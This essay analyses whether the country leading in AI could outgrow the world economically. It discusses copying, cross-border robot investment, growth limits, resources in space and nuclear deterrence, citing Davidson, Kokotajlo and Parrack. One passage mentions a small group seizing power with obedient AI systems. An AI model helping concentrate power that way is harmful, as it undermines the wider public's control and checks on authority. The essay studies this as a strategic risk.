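China and the United States could each hurt the other by withholding supplies. China has the world's largest stock of industrial robots, but its humanoid robot makers depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The robot makers are rapidly moving their hardware supply chain to China, so this dependence may shrink. The United States needs Chinese magnets and rare earths. Neither government has consistently tried to separate the two economies. According to Phenomenal World's *The Beijing Pivot* (2026), they agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing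 to set up joint boards of trade and investment, and discussed resuming rare-earth exports. The restrictions on China's use of foreign computing power followed six months later.

### Copying and its prevention

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting methods others had discovered. More recently, the Chinese developer DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance against computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

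A copying delay protects the leader more when the leader is growing faster. Suppose a follower runs six months behind the leader along the same path. The leader is 1.4 times as large as the follower if output doubles every year, and 20 times as large if it doubles every six weeks. So accelerating growth could leave a follower far behind even if it kept copying just as quickly.

Slowing the copying would be difficult because the companies that own the technology want to sell it. An American company that sells robots abroad makes a profit and raises American GDP, but the buyers also learn how to make robots, which reduces the American share of future output. The company has no reason to consider that loss. The government would have to ban such sales, or charge foreigners enough to make up for the lost advantage, across thousands of products. Many Americans would also object to shutting out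 other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves.

In Forethought's essay, Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He suggests that a small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and then control what the country sold. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He says he holds these conclusions lightly.

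Kokotajlo, who argued that even a small nation could outgrow the world, objected that copying would mostly be too slow to matter. People reverse-engineer products at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, its rivals would still need months or years to copy each product, which would be obsolete by then. He also expected leaks to stop, because no person would know the important secrets and a human spy can't join a team of AI systems in a data centre.

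Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If both sides use equally good AI, someone who can examine a finished product should be able to design a copy faster than the inventor designed the original. He also thought that companies reveal more by selling and publishing than spies steal. Kokotajlo had been imagining a leader with superintelligence whose rivals had nothing close to it, and he agreed that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if every country had superintelligence.

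They then considered a six-month gap during a period of very fast AI improvement. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and accepted that the follower might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the rapid improvement to end and the follower to have AI about as good soon afterwards. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, the follower would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the rapid AI improvement and the industrial explosion to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

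At Binder's pace of about one doubling a year, six months would be too short for that, as in the earlier example of Israel.

Growth can also leave the leader's territory when the leader's AI runs factories abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI runs German factories, but the output would count as German and the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo compared this to the factories and plantations that Europeans built in their colonies, which did little to make the colonies powerful. The comparison fits only if the owner's government can control the site by force.

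### A precedent for the winners

Davidson's last objection is that once a bloc had outgrown everyone else, its members would know how to do the same to each other. He imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then leave the other 25 behind, then 14 of the 26 could do the same, and so on down to 2. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

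He offers several replies. The members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together, since no smaller group inside the bloc would have a similar cause to unite it. AI might help them make promises they couldn't break. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing.

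The objection is strongest against the alliance he considers most likely. The alliance would have 50.5 percent of world GDP and the United States alone 25 percent, almost half of the alliance's economy. A small gain on its partners would let the United States outgrow them too. Japan and the European countries would have good reason to keep some essential technology for themselves, and a reason to keep trading with China.

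### Where investors would send robots

Trade in machines and the movement of savings could shift production between countries even if governments did nothing. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) models two countries where workers do not migrate but robots move to wherever they earn the highest return. Either a robot or a worker can do each task, but robots are better suited to some tasks than others.

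While people still do many of the tasks, each robot added in a country earns a little less than the one before because workers are scarce, as with other machines today. Investors then send some robots to the other country.

When robots do nearly every task, an additional robot earns almost as much as the previous one, so the more productive country keeps adding robots and growing. The other country gets only as many robots as its workers can usefully complement and then stops growing. Momoda and colleagues find that even a slight difference in robot productivity produces this result.

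The size of each country's existing industry doesn't affect the outcome. Large could start with three times Small's stock and still stop growing if robots were slightly more productive in Small. Robots might be more productive in the United States because of better AI, or in China because of nearby suppliers.

People in the country that stops growing wouldn't necessarily become poorer than their neighbours. They would own shares in the robots abroad, and in the model their consumption grows as fast as everyone else's. But the factories, and any weapons made in them, would be in another country.

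Momoda and colleagues say that their main results would hold even if each country built its own robots and couldn't move them. Savers could still choose which country's robots to fund. The robots Davidson describes, by contrast, stay where the first factories were. A government worried about losing its industry could restrict investment abroad, and robots at home could then keep multiplying at their own slower rate.

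The model leaves out land, electricity and ore, which would grow scarce in a country that attracted all the world's robots. Their rising cost would push some investment elsewhere. The model also has no construction delays, so production shifts much more smoothly than it would in reality.

Data from 62 countries between 1994 and 2019 give the model some support. Among countries with many robots per worker, those whose robot stock grew faster also had faster GDP growth, but there was no significant relationship among countries with few robots per worker. This is weak evidence about full automation, because the robots did a small share of the work and faster growth may have led countries to buy more robots.

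### When growth stops

A leading country may lose its advantage once its growth ends. Davidson points out that a country far ahead on technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology allows, and other countries would then catch up.

If Large and Small start on the same day in the earlier three-doubling case, Large grows 512-fold in just under three years and is then 93 times as large as Small. If Large stops there because it has run out of energy or land, Small keeps growing, by now very fast, and reaches Large's size 18 months later. That delay is as long as the head start Small would have needed to stay level with Large.

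The smaller economy might stop growing at a smaller size, since it can use only the resources it has. If sunlight were the main limit, each country's land area would matter more in the end than its first factories, and China and the United States have about the same amount of land. Either could also buy resources from other countries or use the open ocean. The final relative size of their industries might depend little on their relative size at the start or on who started first.

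A country 93 times its rival's size could use the 18 months to take resources that nobody owns or to prevent the rival from expanding.

### Resources in space

The largest unclaimed resource is sunlight that misses the Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the planet, so industry in space could in principle grow far larger than industry on the ground ever could. Davidson argues that expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its rivals could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

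It is less clear that a country could take more than its share. If the United States had 60 percent of world output, other countries might stop it from claiming everything, because they would know what they stood to lose. But early arrivals might have advantages that latecomers couldn't overcome. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, reaching places such as the Moon's south pole first can bring influence over later access and resource use.

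Parrack and Davidson discuss several such advantages in their November 2026 conversation for Forethought. The first country would have its choice of scarce orbits and more chances to improve its designs, and it could build with material not launched from Earth. They also consider whether the United States could use its expected 99 percent share of launch capacity to keep rivals out, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites.

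A smaller economy that had fallen behind on the ground could still take the lead in space. Suppose each country's space industry grows from the machines it launches, and only launch capacity limits how many it can send. With 99 percent of launch capacity to its rival's 1 percent, the United States would start 99 times as large, a lead of 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that lead equals more than six years of growth, compared with 19 months for a threefold lead on Earth.

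Space industry would start out tiny, and nobody has yet shown that machines could copy themselves in space. If it began at a millionth of the size of industry on Earth and doubled every year, it would take 20 years to catch up. In that time, the country that was stronger on Earth could build its own rockets or threaten its rival's launch sites.

### When the countries compare their power

An industrial lead that takes years to build doesn't help in a war that starts sooner. In the three-doubling case with a common start, Large is 4.3 times Small's size after one year and 9.2 times after two, and it reaches 93 times only near the end of the third. A war in the first year would therefore take place at close to the original size ratio.

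Even that overstates how much the new industry would matter. Both sides would fight at first with the weapons they already had and whatever their existing factories could quickly produce. The existing industrial base therefore matters most in the first years, even if the country that started earlier would be ahead in the long run.

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between industry and power at any date. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times that of North Korea, but the United States can't dictate terms to either, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. A much larger economy wouldn't change this unless it produced a way to destroy the other side's missiles before launch or stop them in flight. Parrack and Davidson ask whether American dominance in space could provide one, using interceptors in orbit. Parrack expects the United States to build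 that capability but not use it.
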